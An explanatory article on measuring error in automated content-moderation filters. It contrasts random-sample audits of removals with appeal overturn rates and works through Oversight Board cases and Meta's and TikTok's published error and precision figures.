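# Auditing an Automated Content Filter with a Random Sample of Removed Posts

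## What the filter does and which errors an audit measures

An automated content filter is software that checks posts on a social media platform against the platform's rules and takes down or blocks the ones that appear to break them (both count as a removal). Big platforms receive far more posts than their staff could read, so many removals happen without human review. Some of these removals are mistakes. To find out how many, auditors judge a set of removals against the rules and count the ones that were wrong. The result depends heavily on which removals they review. Platforms often use the ones that users contest, since staff review those anyway, but contested removals may differ from the rest in many ways. A random sample of everything the filter removed avoids that problem.

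### One post, from score to appeal

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram for Pink October, a breast cancer awareness campaign. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms with short captions in Portuguese, and five of the photographs showed uncovered female nipples. A filter removed the post. Few removals leave much of a public record, but this one reached the Oversight Board, which Instagram's owner, Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021), set up to review its content decisions. The Board's *Case Decision 2020-004-IG-UA* documents most of what happened to the post.

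The filter was a machine-learning classifier for nudity. Engineers train such a classifier on a large set of posts that human reviewers have marked as breaking or not breaking a rule. It then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the post is to break the rule. The platform sets thresholds that determine what happens at each score. To use invented numbers, the software might remove every post that scores 0.95 or more, send posts between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest up. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* describes a similar split, in which some systems only flag posts for human review and others remove posts automatically. The company promises more manual review where it has less confidence in the automation. No one reviewed the Brazilian post before it was removed, so its score presumably met the threshold for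 automatic removal.

The Board and Facebook disagreed about why the post scored so high. The Board thought the software had failed to recognise the words "breast cancer" in Portuguese. Facebook denied this. It said that it cannot exempt every post containing those words, because people add them to forbidden pictures to get them past the filter, and that the classifier had few examples to learn from, because breast cancer posts are so rare compared with ordinary nudity. An audit counts the removal as one error either way, although the cause matters to the engineers who have to fix the filter.

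The notice to the user cited Instagram's Community Guidelines and did not mention automation. The user appealed, but it is unclear whether a person ever read the appeal, because Facebook was short of reviewers during the pandemic and had said that some appeals would get no human review. The user then went to the Board. After the Board took the case, Facebook called the removal a mistake and restored the post, but by then it was December and the campaign month was over. Facebook learned of the error only through the Board's process, so it would probably never have known if the user had given up after the first notice.

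### Four outcomes and three measures

A filter can be right or wrong about a post that it removes, and right or wrong about a post that it leaves up. Here is an invented platform on which people publish a million posts in a week:

| | Post breaks the rules | Rules permit the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes it | 9,000 rightly removed | 1,000 wrongly removed | 10,000 |
| Filter leaves it up | 3,000 wrongly left | 987,000 rightly left | 990,000 |
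| Total | 12,000 | 988,000 | 1,000,000 |

Three standard measures come out of these counts:

- Precision is the share of removed posts that did break the rules: 9,000 / 10,000 = 90%. The other 10% is the wrongful-removal share, which always equals 1 minus precision.
- Recall is the share of all rule-breaking posts that the filter removed: 9,000 / 12,000 = 75%.
- The false positive rate is the share of all permitted posts that the filter removed: 1,000 / 988,000, or about 0.1%.

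The wrongful-removal share and the false positive rate are both based on the same 1,000 mistakes. The first is the number of mistakes divided by the number of removals, and the second is that number divided by the number of permitted posts. Here the results differ by a factor of about a hundred. Dividing by all posts also gives 0.1%. Readers can't calculate the wrongful-removal share from a figure like the "less than 0.1%" in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) without knowing how many posts the platform removed.

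Precision also depends on what people post. Suppose the platform runs the same filter in a community where only 1,200 posts in a million break the rules, instead of 12,000. Recall is still 75%, so the filter correctly removes 900 posts. The false positive rate is also unchanged, so it wrongly removes about 1,011. Precision has fallen from 90% to 47%, which means more than half of the removals are mistakes. A filter therefore has no single precision that holds for every set of posts.

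Precision and recall also depend on the threshold. If the platform raises it, the filter might remove only 7,000 posts in the original week, 6,800 of them rightly. Precision rises to 97%, but recall drops to 57% because another 2,200 rule-breaking posts stay up. A platform can usually lower its share of wrongful removals this way, so high precision is weak evidence of a good filter unless someone has also checked recall.

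The measures require different samples. To estimate precision, reviewers need only judge a random sample of the 10,000 removed posts and calculate the share that broke the rules. Estimating recall requires information about the 3,000 rule-breaking posts that the filter missed, which are among the 990,000 posts still up. A reviewer who drew 1,000 of the posts still up at random would expect to find about three that broke the rules, far too few for a decent estimate. The false positive rate also depends on posts left up, because most permitted posts are among them.

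Facebook faced a version of this difficulty in 2019. It already sampled views to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, and outside advisers asked it to report the share of posts that break the rules as well. Facebook answered in *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019) that this would require a new labelling and measurement effort, partly because views are so unevenly spread over posts that the existing sample would give a very uncertain count. Auditing a sample of removals takes much less work, but it measures only precision and the wrongful-removal share, not recall.

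### Wrong by the platform's own rules

A removal is wrongful if the platform's own rules, correctly applied, permit the post. The Brazilian post shows why the definition includes "correctly applied". Instagram's short guidelines prohibited nudity. The longer version made exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. However, Facebook's Community Standards, which also applied on Instagram and took precedence, expressly allowed uncovered nipples for that purpose. An auditor using Instagram's guidelines alone would have marked the removal as correct. Auditors therefore need to establish which rules take precedence before they review any posts.

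The definition does not cover whether the rules are good. Several people who sent comments to the Board argued that Facebook's nudity policy discriminated against women, and the Board itself tested the removal against international human rights standards as well as the company's policies. An audit of the filter cannot settle those criticisms, because it counts a removal as right whenever the filter correctly enforces a rule, even an unjust one. The practical advantage of this narrow standard is that a platform cannot dismiss the result as a disagreement about policy, since the audit applies the platform's own policy.

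An audit could also measure errors against users' understanding of the rules. The 2019 advisers suggested checking reviewers' judgments against that understanding as well as the company's internal interpretation. Facebook declined, saying that users often do not know or understand the Community Standards. That seems a fair reason not to score a filter by users' expectations.

Even the platform's own rules do not settle every case. Facebook said that a major reason accuracy is hard to define is that some content is always "ambiguous", and reasonable people applying the same standard will disagree about it. Any count of wrongful removals will therefore be somewhat imprecise. This problem does not affect posts like the one from Brazil, which in the Board's view clearly fell within the exception.

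### Where the proposal came from

The advisers were the Data Transparency Advisory Group, seven academics whom Facebook asked to assess the figures it published about enforcing its rules. Two Yale professors, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler, chaired the group. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began so that their pay could not depend on their conclusions.

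The group made 15 recommendations in May 2019. As Facebook restated them, the first was to release accuracy rates, and the second was to release rates of appeal and reversal "separately from an accuracy metric". The public would then see how often appeals succeed without having to treat that number as a measure of how often the platform is right. Facebook acted quickly on the second recommendation. Its next enforcement report included how much content people appealed and how much the company restored, as Plumb announced in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*. On accuracy, Facebook offered only to keep exploring what a meaningful metric might be.

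Plumb, then Facebook's head of product policy research, also reported that the group found the company's method of auditing the accuracy of its content review well designed, "if executed as described". The condition matters because the group worked from Facebook's descriptions and did not audit the underlying data. Some kind of internal accuracy audit evidently existed by 2019.

In its January 2021 decision on the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board recommended an internal audit that would continuously analyse "a statistically representative sample of automated content removal decisions" to reverse mistakes and learn from them. Random sampling is the usual way to get such a sample. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but recommendations like this one do not.

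The Board did not ask Facebook to publish the audit's findings. In a separate recommendation, it asked Facebook to publish the number of automated removals under each standard and the proportion "subsequently reversed following human review". The two recommendations would have worked better as one, because if people review only the removals that users appeal, the proportion reversed leaves out every mistake that nobody contested.

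The outcome of the audit proposal is hard to trace. Meta's response page covers six recommendations from the case, but not the sample audit. The numbering is also confusing because the company assigned its own numbers, as Facebook (2021) noted in its first quarterly update on the Board. Recommendation 5 is the sample audit in the Board's count, but in Meta's it is a request to tell users when automation has acted on their posts.

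Meta did not refuse the audit that the Oversight Board had recommended, but described it as work it already did. The Board's *Breast Self-Exam*, the summary of a later case, reports that Meta published nothing to demonstrate this. In that case, Meta removed an animated video on breast self-examination under the same nudity policy, nine years after a user in Spain shared it in 2014, then restored it when the Board asked. The Board's table of recommendations rates Meta's response on the audit "Not Comprehensive".

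Outsiders have no figure with which to check Meta's claim, though it may well be true. A company that runs classifiers on this scale has good reason to check samples of their output, and the advisers had seen a description of something similar. Douek (2021) complained more broadly in *The Oversight Board Moment You Should've Been Waiting For* that many of the commitments in Facebook's first replies to the Board were vague, and that the company supplied no metrics for judging its progress.

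### The dispute of November 2026

The question has become more pressing as Meta hands more content review to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take on more of its content enforcement over the next few years and that it would rely less on outside vendors. The new tools use large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cited an Axios report that AI was already doing half of the company's content review by June. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year.

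In November Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. They also said that some of the remaining teams have half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta rejected these criticisms and said that in its latest tests the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations.

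The employees can know that bad removals happen, but they can't tell how common they are from the cases that happen to reach them. Meta's figures are comparisons without a baseline. If human reviewers wrongly remove 1,000 posts, 13% fewer is 870. If they wrongly remove 5,000, it is 4,350. Douek raised the same problem in 2021. When Facebook said that it typically automated removals only where the software was at least as accurate as its reviewers, she asked how bad the reviewers were. It is also unclear whether "mistakes" in Meta's statement means only wrongful removals.

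Meta probably has the data for a better answer. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes comparing each system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before deployment, and tracking accuracy afterwards. The averages Meta has released may also hide large differences between kinds of content. In March it reported that AI had cut mistakes by more than 60% in early tests on adult sexual solicitation. If the tests are roughly comparable, an overall figure of 13% implies that the systems did much worse on some other kind of content.

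Languages could differ in the same way. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 900 posts in English and 100 in other languages, while an AI system reviewing the same posts wrongly removes 720 in English and 150 in other languages. Total wrongful removals fall 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but those outside English rise 50%. Meta's average and its employees' complaint would then both be true.

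## Why appealed posts cannot stand in for all removed posts

Platforms already record, in every language, the removals that users appealed and the platform then reversed. These are easy to count, but comparing them by language is not a reliable way to tell whether Meta's AI systems do worse outside English. A wrongful removal enters the record only if the user learns of it, has a way to appeal, and does so, and someone at the platform then reviews the case and agrees. Mistakes drop out at every step. Correct removals drop out too, usually at a different rate, so the overturn rate is a bad measure of error.

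### From removal to reversal

Users can't contest a removal they don't know about. *User Appeals*, an undated guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes a common arrangement in which the platform sends a notice with a link to an appeal form. But notices can fail to inform users. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports on a new ban appeal form developed with the volunteer moderators of r/pics, a picture-sharing community on Reddit. In the pilot, a software fault left the reason out of 4 of 88 ban messages. Of the 34 users who were given a reason and completed the form, 11 answered that they did not know why they were banned. Users who never appeal may well read their notices even less carefully than these users, who cared enough to fill in a form.

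Some removals cannot be appealed. Instagram, for example, excludes certain types, according to *How To Appeal*, an undated guide from the Onlinecensorship project. Platforms also reject some appeals without examining them, for example because they arrived too late or because a heavier penalty has made them irrelevant. If the filter removed any of these posts by mistake, the error will not appear among the reversals.

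Removed posts are probably missing from appeals data mostly because users don't appeal. In the EU in September 2023, TikTok removed about 4 million videos and ads and received about 472,000 appeals, or roughly 12 for every 100 removals (TikTok, 2023). Some of those appeals were about live-streaming restrictions rather than removed videos or ads.

TSPA argues that deliberate rule-breakers seldom bother to appeal, and that people who do appeal usually believe they did nothing wrong and care about the outcome. That would make mistakes more common among appealed removals than among the rest. This is a reasonable guess, but users are poor judges of their own cases. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a removal, and only 18% accepted that it was appropriate. If most people disagree with the removal of their posts,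 correct removals will produce plenty of appeals too.

Users with a good case may also fail to appeal. Earlier research that Atreja and colleagues review found that many people do not know what to write in an appeal, and that some compare the process to "speaking into a void". Others decide that the post isn't worth the trouble, since someone who has lost a joke has less reason to persist than a business that has lost its main advertisement.

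These differences may depend on social group. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues found that transgender and Black survey participants often lost posts that followed the site's rules or fell into a grey area (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*). If people in those groups also appeal less than others, the mistakes that affect them will be the hardest to find in appeal records.

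The best evidence that the appeal process itself changes the overturn rate comes from Atreja and colleagues' main experiment, which ran on r/pics for four months in 2022. They randomly divided 880 banned users who appealed into two groups. Moderators received the control group's 438 appeals directly and granted 48. The other 442 users first had to fill in a form asking what they had done, which rule they had broken and which of five sample comments the community should allow. The form took a median of just under five minutes. Only 131 users completed it, and the moderators granted 42 of their appeals.

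Among reviewed appeals, 11% succeeded in the group without the form and 32% in the group with it. The form was assigned at random, so differences in the bans are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The form mostly deterred people with weak cases. Of those whose first message was abusive, 8.7% completed it, compared with 32.7% of the rest. It may also have deterred some deserving people, such as those with weaker English, but the researchers collected no data that would show this.

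Neither percentage is an error rate. The moderators often granted an appeal because the user seemed to have learned the rules, which does not mean that the ban was a mistake. A form may also affect appeals against filter removals differently. Still, a platform could plausibly raise its overturn rate a great deal in the same way without changing which posts it removes.

Some appeals also go unanswered. The r/pics moderators replied to only 263 of the 438 appeals in the control group. Reviewers often use the same tools and guidance as in the original decision, which helps consistency but can repeat the original mistake. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, call this problem shared blind spots. They also list reversals that do not reveal an error, such as those based on new evidence or goodwill. A rule change can also lead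 to a reversal without an error, because platforms may judge an appeal under the new rule even though the filter correctly applied the old one.

### How appeal behaviour sets the overturn rate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information, shows how much all this matters. Here the new information is that a user appealed. Three quantities are needed:

- *w* is the wrongful-removal share.
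- *a* is the share of wrongful removals that users appeal.
- *b* is the share of rightful removals that users appeal.

The share of appealed removals that are wrongful is then:

*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

If reviewers decide every appeal correctly, this is also the overturn rate. It equals *w* only when *a* = *b*, meaning that users are equally likely to appeal mistakes and correct removals. Platforms can also use these records to divide reversals by all removals, which gives *wa*. That figure equals *w* only if every user with a wrongful removal appeals.

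Take an invented platform whose filter removes 1,000,000 posts in a month, 40,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 15% of the wrongful removals and 3% of the rightful ones. The next month wrongful removals double to 80,000, but users appeal only 7.5% of them:

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Wrongful removals appealed, all reversed | 6,000 | 6,000 |
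| Rightful removals appealed, none reversed | 28,800 | 27,600 |
| Total appeals | 34,800 | 33,600 |
| **Wrongful-removal share** | **4.0%** | **8.0%** |
| Overturn rate | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| Reversals as a share of all removals | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In the first month, the overturn rate is more than four times the true share of removals that were mistakes, while reversals divided by removals give less than a sixth of it. In the second month, the filter makes twice as many mistakes but both figures barely move, so they can't be relied on to show changes in the error rate either. This could happen if the new mistakes affected people who rarely appeal, or if the platform made the appeal button harder to find.

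The overturn rate can also hide reviewers' mistakes. Suppose that in the first month reviewers reverse only 80% of the wrongful removals that reach them, and mistakenly reverse 5% of the rightful ones. They make 6,240 reversals, for an overturn rate of 17.9%. That is almost the same as with perfect review, although 1,440 of the restored posts broke the rules and 1,200 permitted posts stayed down.

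The platform cannot work out the true share from its records. Even with perfect review, the first month's records give it only two equations, *wa* = 0.6% and (1 − *w*)*b* = 2.88%, with three unknowns. A wrongful-removal share of 1% fits them if users appeal 60% of wrongful removals and 2.9% of rightful ones. A share of 20% fits just as well if the rates are 3% and 3.6%. Any share from 0.6% to 97.1% is possible. The share cannot be below 0.6%, since the platform has conceded those 6,000 removals, but the true share is much higher.

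Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* describes a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy reads this as a sign of at least some increase in unjust removals. Their number does seem to have risen, but their share of all removals may not have, because doubling removals at the same precision would also double the mistakes. The overturn rate more than doubled that quarter, while reversals per action rose by only about half that factor. Davy declines to estimate precision from such data because the propensity to appeal "varies considerably from person to person and group to group".

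Comparing languages runs into the same trouble. The first month's removals might divide like this, if users in both languages appeal 3% of rightful removals:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 16,000 (2%) | 24,000 (12%) |
| Share of wrongful removals appealed | 1 in 4 | 1 in 12 |
| Reversals | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| Overturn rate | 14.5% | 27.5% |

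Language A yields twice as many reversals as B, although B has more wrongful removals. A platform that assigned engineers in proportion to reversals would give A twice as many as B. The overturn rate correctly ranks B as worse, but it makes a sixfold difference look less than twofold. If users of B appealed 9% of rightful removals instead of 3%, B's overturn rate would fall to 11.2%, and B would appear to have the better filter.

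### What platforms and regulators have published

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, but it does not define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that this lets each platform choose the measure that suits it best.

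TikTok chose to measure error using appeals. In its first report under the law, for September 2023, it defined error as "the proportion of videos and ads that were reinstated following an appeal" and put the rate for its automated systems at about 6%. It defined accuracy, which it put at 94%, as the proportion that users appealed and TikTok did not reinstate. Taken literally, these definitions mean that about 6% of appeals against automated removals succeeded.

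The totals at the back of the report suggest that the published 6% is reversals divided by all removals, which treats every removal nobody appealed as correct. TikTok restored 267,140 items that month, equal to 6.6% of the number of removals but 57% of the number of appeals. This is an inference. The totals combine human and automated decisions, and TikTok cautions against comparing them directly because some appeals concern removals from an earlier period. The 6% could still be the share of appeals against the filter that succeeded, but only if those appeals failed far more often than appeals against human moderators.

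TikTok's second report, for the last three months of 2023, gave an error rate of 1.4%. TikTok disclosed that it had changed the definition to cover restrictions as well as removals. A restriction leaves the post up but limits who sees it, for instance by keeping it out of recommendations. There were 60.7 million restrictions and 13 million removals, so the change made the rate's denominator much larger.

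Simple division, subject to the same warnings, suggests that the new definition accounts for most of the apparent improvement:

| | September 2023 | October to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate TikTok published | about 6% | 1.4% |
| Items restored, as a share of appeals | 57% | 59% |
| Items restored, as a share of removals | 6.6% | 7.3% |
| Items restored, as a share of removals and restrictions | 1.5% | 1.3% |

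The error rate fell by about three quarters on the first measure in the table and rose slightly on the second and third. Nothing in these totals suggests that the filter became much more accurate. The second report also gives rates by country, from 0.4% in Slovakia to 2.8% in Greece. The filter may have made seven times as many mistakes per decision in Greece as in Slovakia, or Greek users may have been more willing to appeal.

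In a reporting template issued in 2024, the European Commission explicitly asks platforms for precision and recall. But according to Agarwal and colleagues, the template lets platforms calculate accuracy from the outcomes of complaints. A platform that did so could raise its published accuracy by granting fewer complaints.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed through the platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply. These decisions include account suspensions and reductions in visibility, and people rather than automated systems made some of them. The Commission rightly presented the figure as evidence that users were exercising their rights. The overturn rate covers only appealed decisions, so it does not mean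 that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong.

Readers can easily mistake the success rate of appeals for the error rate of all moderation decisions, as one news report did. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million decisions by TikTok and Meta, and 35% of the challenges succeeded. The trade news site PPC Land reported that "more than one-third of content moderation decisions" by these platforms had been unjustified. The article acknowledged that users had challenged a fraction of all moderation actions, but still took the 35% as a sign of systematic over-removal by automated systems. The success rate can't support that conclusion. If the two companies had made 200 million decisions, for example, the 5.6 million reversals would be 2.8% of the total, and the number of unchallenged mistakes would remain unknown.

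The approval rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reported approving 42% of user appeals, rejecting 48% and classifying 10% as duplicates. Leaving out the duplicates raises the approval rate to 47%.

Outside review means the platform no longer judges its own decisions, but it adds another stage of selection. The DSA lets users take disputes to certified independent bodies. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 lists nearly 1,800 decisions about removed content. In about two thirds of these cases, the platform never supplied the post, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default. It examined the post in nearly 600 cases and overturned 52% of those removals.

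A removal could be among those 600 only if the person affected knew that the centre existed, and the centre complains that platforms do too little to tell users about such bodies. That person also had to complete a form in one of seven languages about a type of removal the centre covers, and the platform had to hand over the post. The 52% is probably a fair account of what the centre found in the cases it examined, but those cases are a tiny and unusual part of all removals.

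Across all its dispute types, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Counting its 7,378 default decisions as overturned would raise that to 88%, though no one at the centre had judged the missing content in those cases. The Oversight Board is even more selective. Chala counted 147 of its decisions from 2020 to 2025 and found them concentrated in a few countries.

### When reweighting can repair the bias

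Medical researchers face a similar problem when they measure how well a diagnostic test works. They compare the test's results with a more definitive examination, such as a biopsy. Doctors are reluctant to order biopsies for patients who appear healthy, so most patients who get one have already tested positive. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A test flags 80 of them and misses 20, and it also flags 90 healthy people. Doctors perform biopsies on all 170 patients with a positive result but on only 83 of the 830 with a negative one. If those 83 are typical of the 830, the doctors find two of the 20 missed cases. They now know of 82 patients with the disease, 80 of whom tested positive, so the test seems to catch 98% of cases when it really catches 80%.

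*Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) shows how to correct for this. In the example, the doctors examined one in ten of the patients with negative results, so each case they found among them should count as ten. This restores the missing 18 cases and brings the estimate back to 80%. The correction depends on the 83 patients they examined being like the 747 they didn't. This is plausible if the doctors chose patients using only information in the records, such as the test result and the patient's age. The correction fails if they chose people who looked ill in a way nobody wrote down.

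The same correction can work for appeals. The platform divides its removals into groups, calculates the overturn rate in each, and averages those rates according to each group's share of all removals. Suppose the error rates in languages A and B are still 2% and 12%, but users of A appeal 10% of their removals and users of B appeal 1%, whether or not the removal was wrong. The platform receives 82,000 appeals and reverses 1,840, an overturn rate of 2.2%. This is too low because A supplies nearly all the appeals. Reweighting gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%, the true error rate.

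In the original example, users are more likely to appeal a removal if it was wrong. The overturn rates are 14.5% in language A and 27.5% in language B, and their weighted average is 17.1%. The unweighted rate was 17.2% and the true rate is 4%, so reweighting removes almost none of the bias. Reweighting by language adjusts for differences between the languages, but most of the bias comes from differences between appealed and unappealed removals within each language.

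It might help if the platform also divided removals into smaller groups by rule, filter score, type of post and age of account. For the correction to work fully, though, appealed and unappealed removals in each group would have to contain the same share of mistakes. That is unlikely, because users know things that are not in the platform's data, such as whether a picture was for a health campaign or a slur was a joke between friends. Such facts can make a removal wrongful and also make the user more likely to contest it. The filter might not have removed the post if it had been able to take them into account.

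In *The selective labels problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of hidden information, using bail as their main example. Researchers can see whether a defendant fails to appear in court only if a judge released that person, and judges may act on things they notice in the courtroom that are missing from the data. Two defendants who look identical in the data may therefore differ in ways that affected both the judge's decision and the risk of failing to appear. Reweighting on the recorded facts cannot remove that difference. Lakkaraju and colleagues instead relied on some judges releasing far more defendants than others, an approach that works best when cases reach judges more or less at random.

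A platform could randomly make appeals easier for some users, much as the r/pics experiment made them harder, and see what kinds of removal the extra appeals concern. But many users would still not appeal, however easy the form was, and their removals would have no verdict. The platform also cannot use appeal records to check whether its groups are fine enough, because that check requires verdicts on removals that nobody appealed. Reviewers could supply those verdicts by judging a random sample of unappealed removals, but that would begin the audit that reweighting was meant to avoid.

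### Retraining the filter on appeals

Platforms may also want to use appeal decisions as training data, because each one supplies a removed post and a second opinion on whether the filter should have removed it, at no extra cost. TikTok's reports mention that human moderators' work provides feedback for its models, and moderators handle some of its appeals. Appeals are fine to use among other examples, but retraining a filter only on them causes problems.

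In the first month of the running example, engineers would receive 4,000 corrected mistakes in language A and 2,000 in language B. These make up a quarter of the filter's mistakes in A but only a twelfth of those in B, where it performs much worse. Suppose retraining halves the mistakes in A and leaves B unchanged, and users go on appealing at the same rates. Wrongful removals fall by a fifth, from 40,000 to 32,000. Reversals fall by a third, from 6,000 to 4,000, and the overturn rate falls from 17.2% to 12.2%. The appeal figures therefore overstate the filter's improvement, and B now accounts for 75% of its mistakes, up from 60%.

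Permitted posts are also overrepresented among appeals, making up about 17% of appealed posts but only 4% of all removed posts. A filter trained on appealed posts without adjustment could greatly overestimate the share of permitted posts among its removals, and so leave up more posts that break the rules. The engineers could adjust for this if they knew the true share, but they cannot learn it from appeals.

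Reviewers' mistakes would also enter the training data. When a reviewer wrongly rejects an appeal, the post goes back to the filter labelled as a violation, and the filter becomes more likely to remove similar posts. Users who have lost one appeal over such a post may not file another, so wrongful removals could become more common while the number of reversals fell.

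## Comparing appeals with random samples where both exist

The fairest comparison would use both appeals and a random sample to assess one filter's removals from the same period. Users would appeal as usual, and reviewers would assess the sample without knowing which posts users had appealed. Meta has published figures of both kinds, but they are not a controlled test of a filter because the sample and the appeals cover different places and periods, and both include removals by human reviewers. The figures still give some idea of how much the two measures can differ on a real platform.

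### How Meta estimates its mistakes

Meta began publishing precision in December 2025, more than six years after its outside advisers asked for accuracy rates. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains the method. Reviewers examine samples of content that the company acted against on Facebook or Instagram and label whether each item broke the rules. Sometimes two people label the same item, and if they disagree, a third decides. Meta reports the result as a range with 95% confidence, meaning that if it repeated the exercise 100 times with new samples, about 95 of the ranges should contain the true value.

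A misprint on that page reverses the meaning of its main example. Meta supposes that precision is 98% to 99%, then describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating". The word should be "correctly", which Meta uses when it repeats the numbers further down.

The measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions under the Community Standards, and Meta does not say which ones it leaves out. It also combines the filter's removals with those of human reviewers. In the EU in the first half of 2025, automation accounted for 99% of Facebook's spam removals but only 15% of its removals for bullying and harassment, so a precision figure for bullying and harassment would mostly reflect human reviewers' decisions.

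Meta also publishes a count of wrongful removals, which it calls false positive volume. The company measures precision separately for each rule, uses it to calculate how many removals under that rule were mistakes, and adds up the results. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains why the rules are measured separately. Facebook removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so precision on spam is a poor guide to precision in the smaller category.

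Suppose a platform removes 300 million posts for spam, 5% of them wrongly, and 8 million for violence and incitement, 30% of them wrongly. It has made 15 million mistakes under the spam rule and 2.4 million under the other. If it applied the spam error rate to both, it would estimate only 0.4 million mistakes for violence and incitement, a sixth of the real number.

Meta's method does not fully prevent this. When a category has too few sampled items for a reliable estimate, the company uses the precision of the next broader group. In the example, the combined error rate is 5.6%, so applying it to violence and incitement would give about 0.45 million mistakes. The platform's total would still be roughly right, but the count for this smaller category would be badly wrong.

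The published results are:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
| Wrongful removals, third quarter of 2025 | about 36.5 million | about 16.2 million |
| Precision, first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The percentages for 2025 come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The counts come from Nightingale's news report *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, which puts "upwards of" before both numbers.

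If 36.5 million removals were wrongful and these were fewer than 10% of the total, Facebook removed more than 365 million items in the quarter. The same reasoning gives about 125 million or more for Instagram. Totals of that size are consistent with Meta's statement that removals were less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on the two platforms.

The share of Instagram removals that were mistakes seems to have fallen from nearly 13% to about 8% in less than a year. That would be a gain for people whose posts are permitted, but Meta's systems may not have become better at telling permitted posts from prohibited ones. In 2025 Meta linked the fall in mistakes to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Like a higher threshold for removal, this could raise precision without any improvement in the software.

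Meta says its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people but gives no baseline, and these figures don't provide one either. To provide it, Meta would have to publish precision separately for its AI systems and its human reviewers.

An average over several months can also hide a brief but serious failure. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called "a very brief period". Suppose the number doubled for one week of a 13-week quarter. The quarterly total of false positives would rise by about 8%, and precision of 90% would fall by less than one percentage point.

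### Facebook's appeals in the EU

According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million items in the EU from January to June 2025, excluding ads and Marketplace listings. It received 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored 786,000 items after a complaint.

About 35% of the complaints succeeded, and the restored items made up 3.3% of removals. Meta estimated from a worldwide sample for the following quarter that about 10% of removals were wrongful. If the share was similar in the EU, the overturn rate was about three and a half times the true error rate, and the share of removals restored was only about a third of it.

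The formula for the overturn rate can also give a rough estimate of how often users appealed. If 10% of the EU removals were wrongful and Meta decided every appeal correctly, users must have appealed about 33% of wrongful removals and 7% of rightful ones. That would make them nearly five times as likely to appeal a wrongful removal, though most wrongful removals would still have gone unappealed.

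These numbers are only illustrative, because the EU may differ from the rest of the world and Meta may have changed its filters between the two periods. As with TikTok's totals, some complaints and restorations relate to removals from earlier periods. Some restorations also don't correct mistakes, because Meta can restore a post that it was right to remove, for instance if a malicious link in it later becomes harmless.

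The differences between rules are harder to put down to timing:

| Rule | Removals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Restored after appeal, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 3.6% | 27% | 1.0% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 14% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6 million | 2.6% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 23% | 17% | 4.0% |
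| Fraud and deception | 0.6 million | 24% | 54% | 13% |
| All rules | 23.8 million | 9.5% | 35% | 3.3% |

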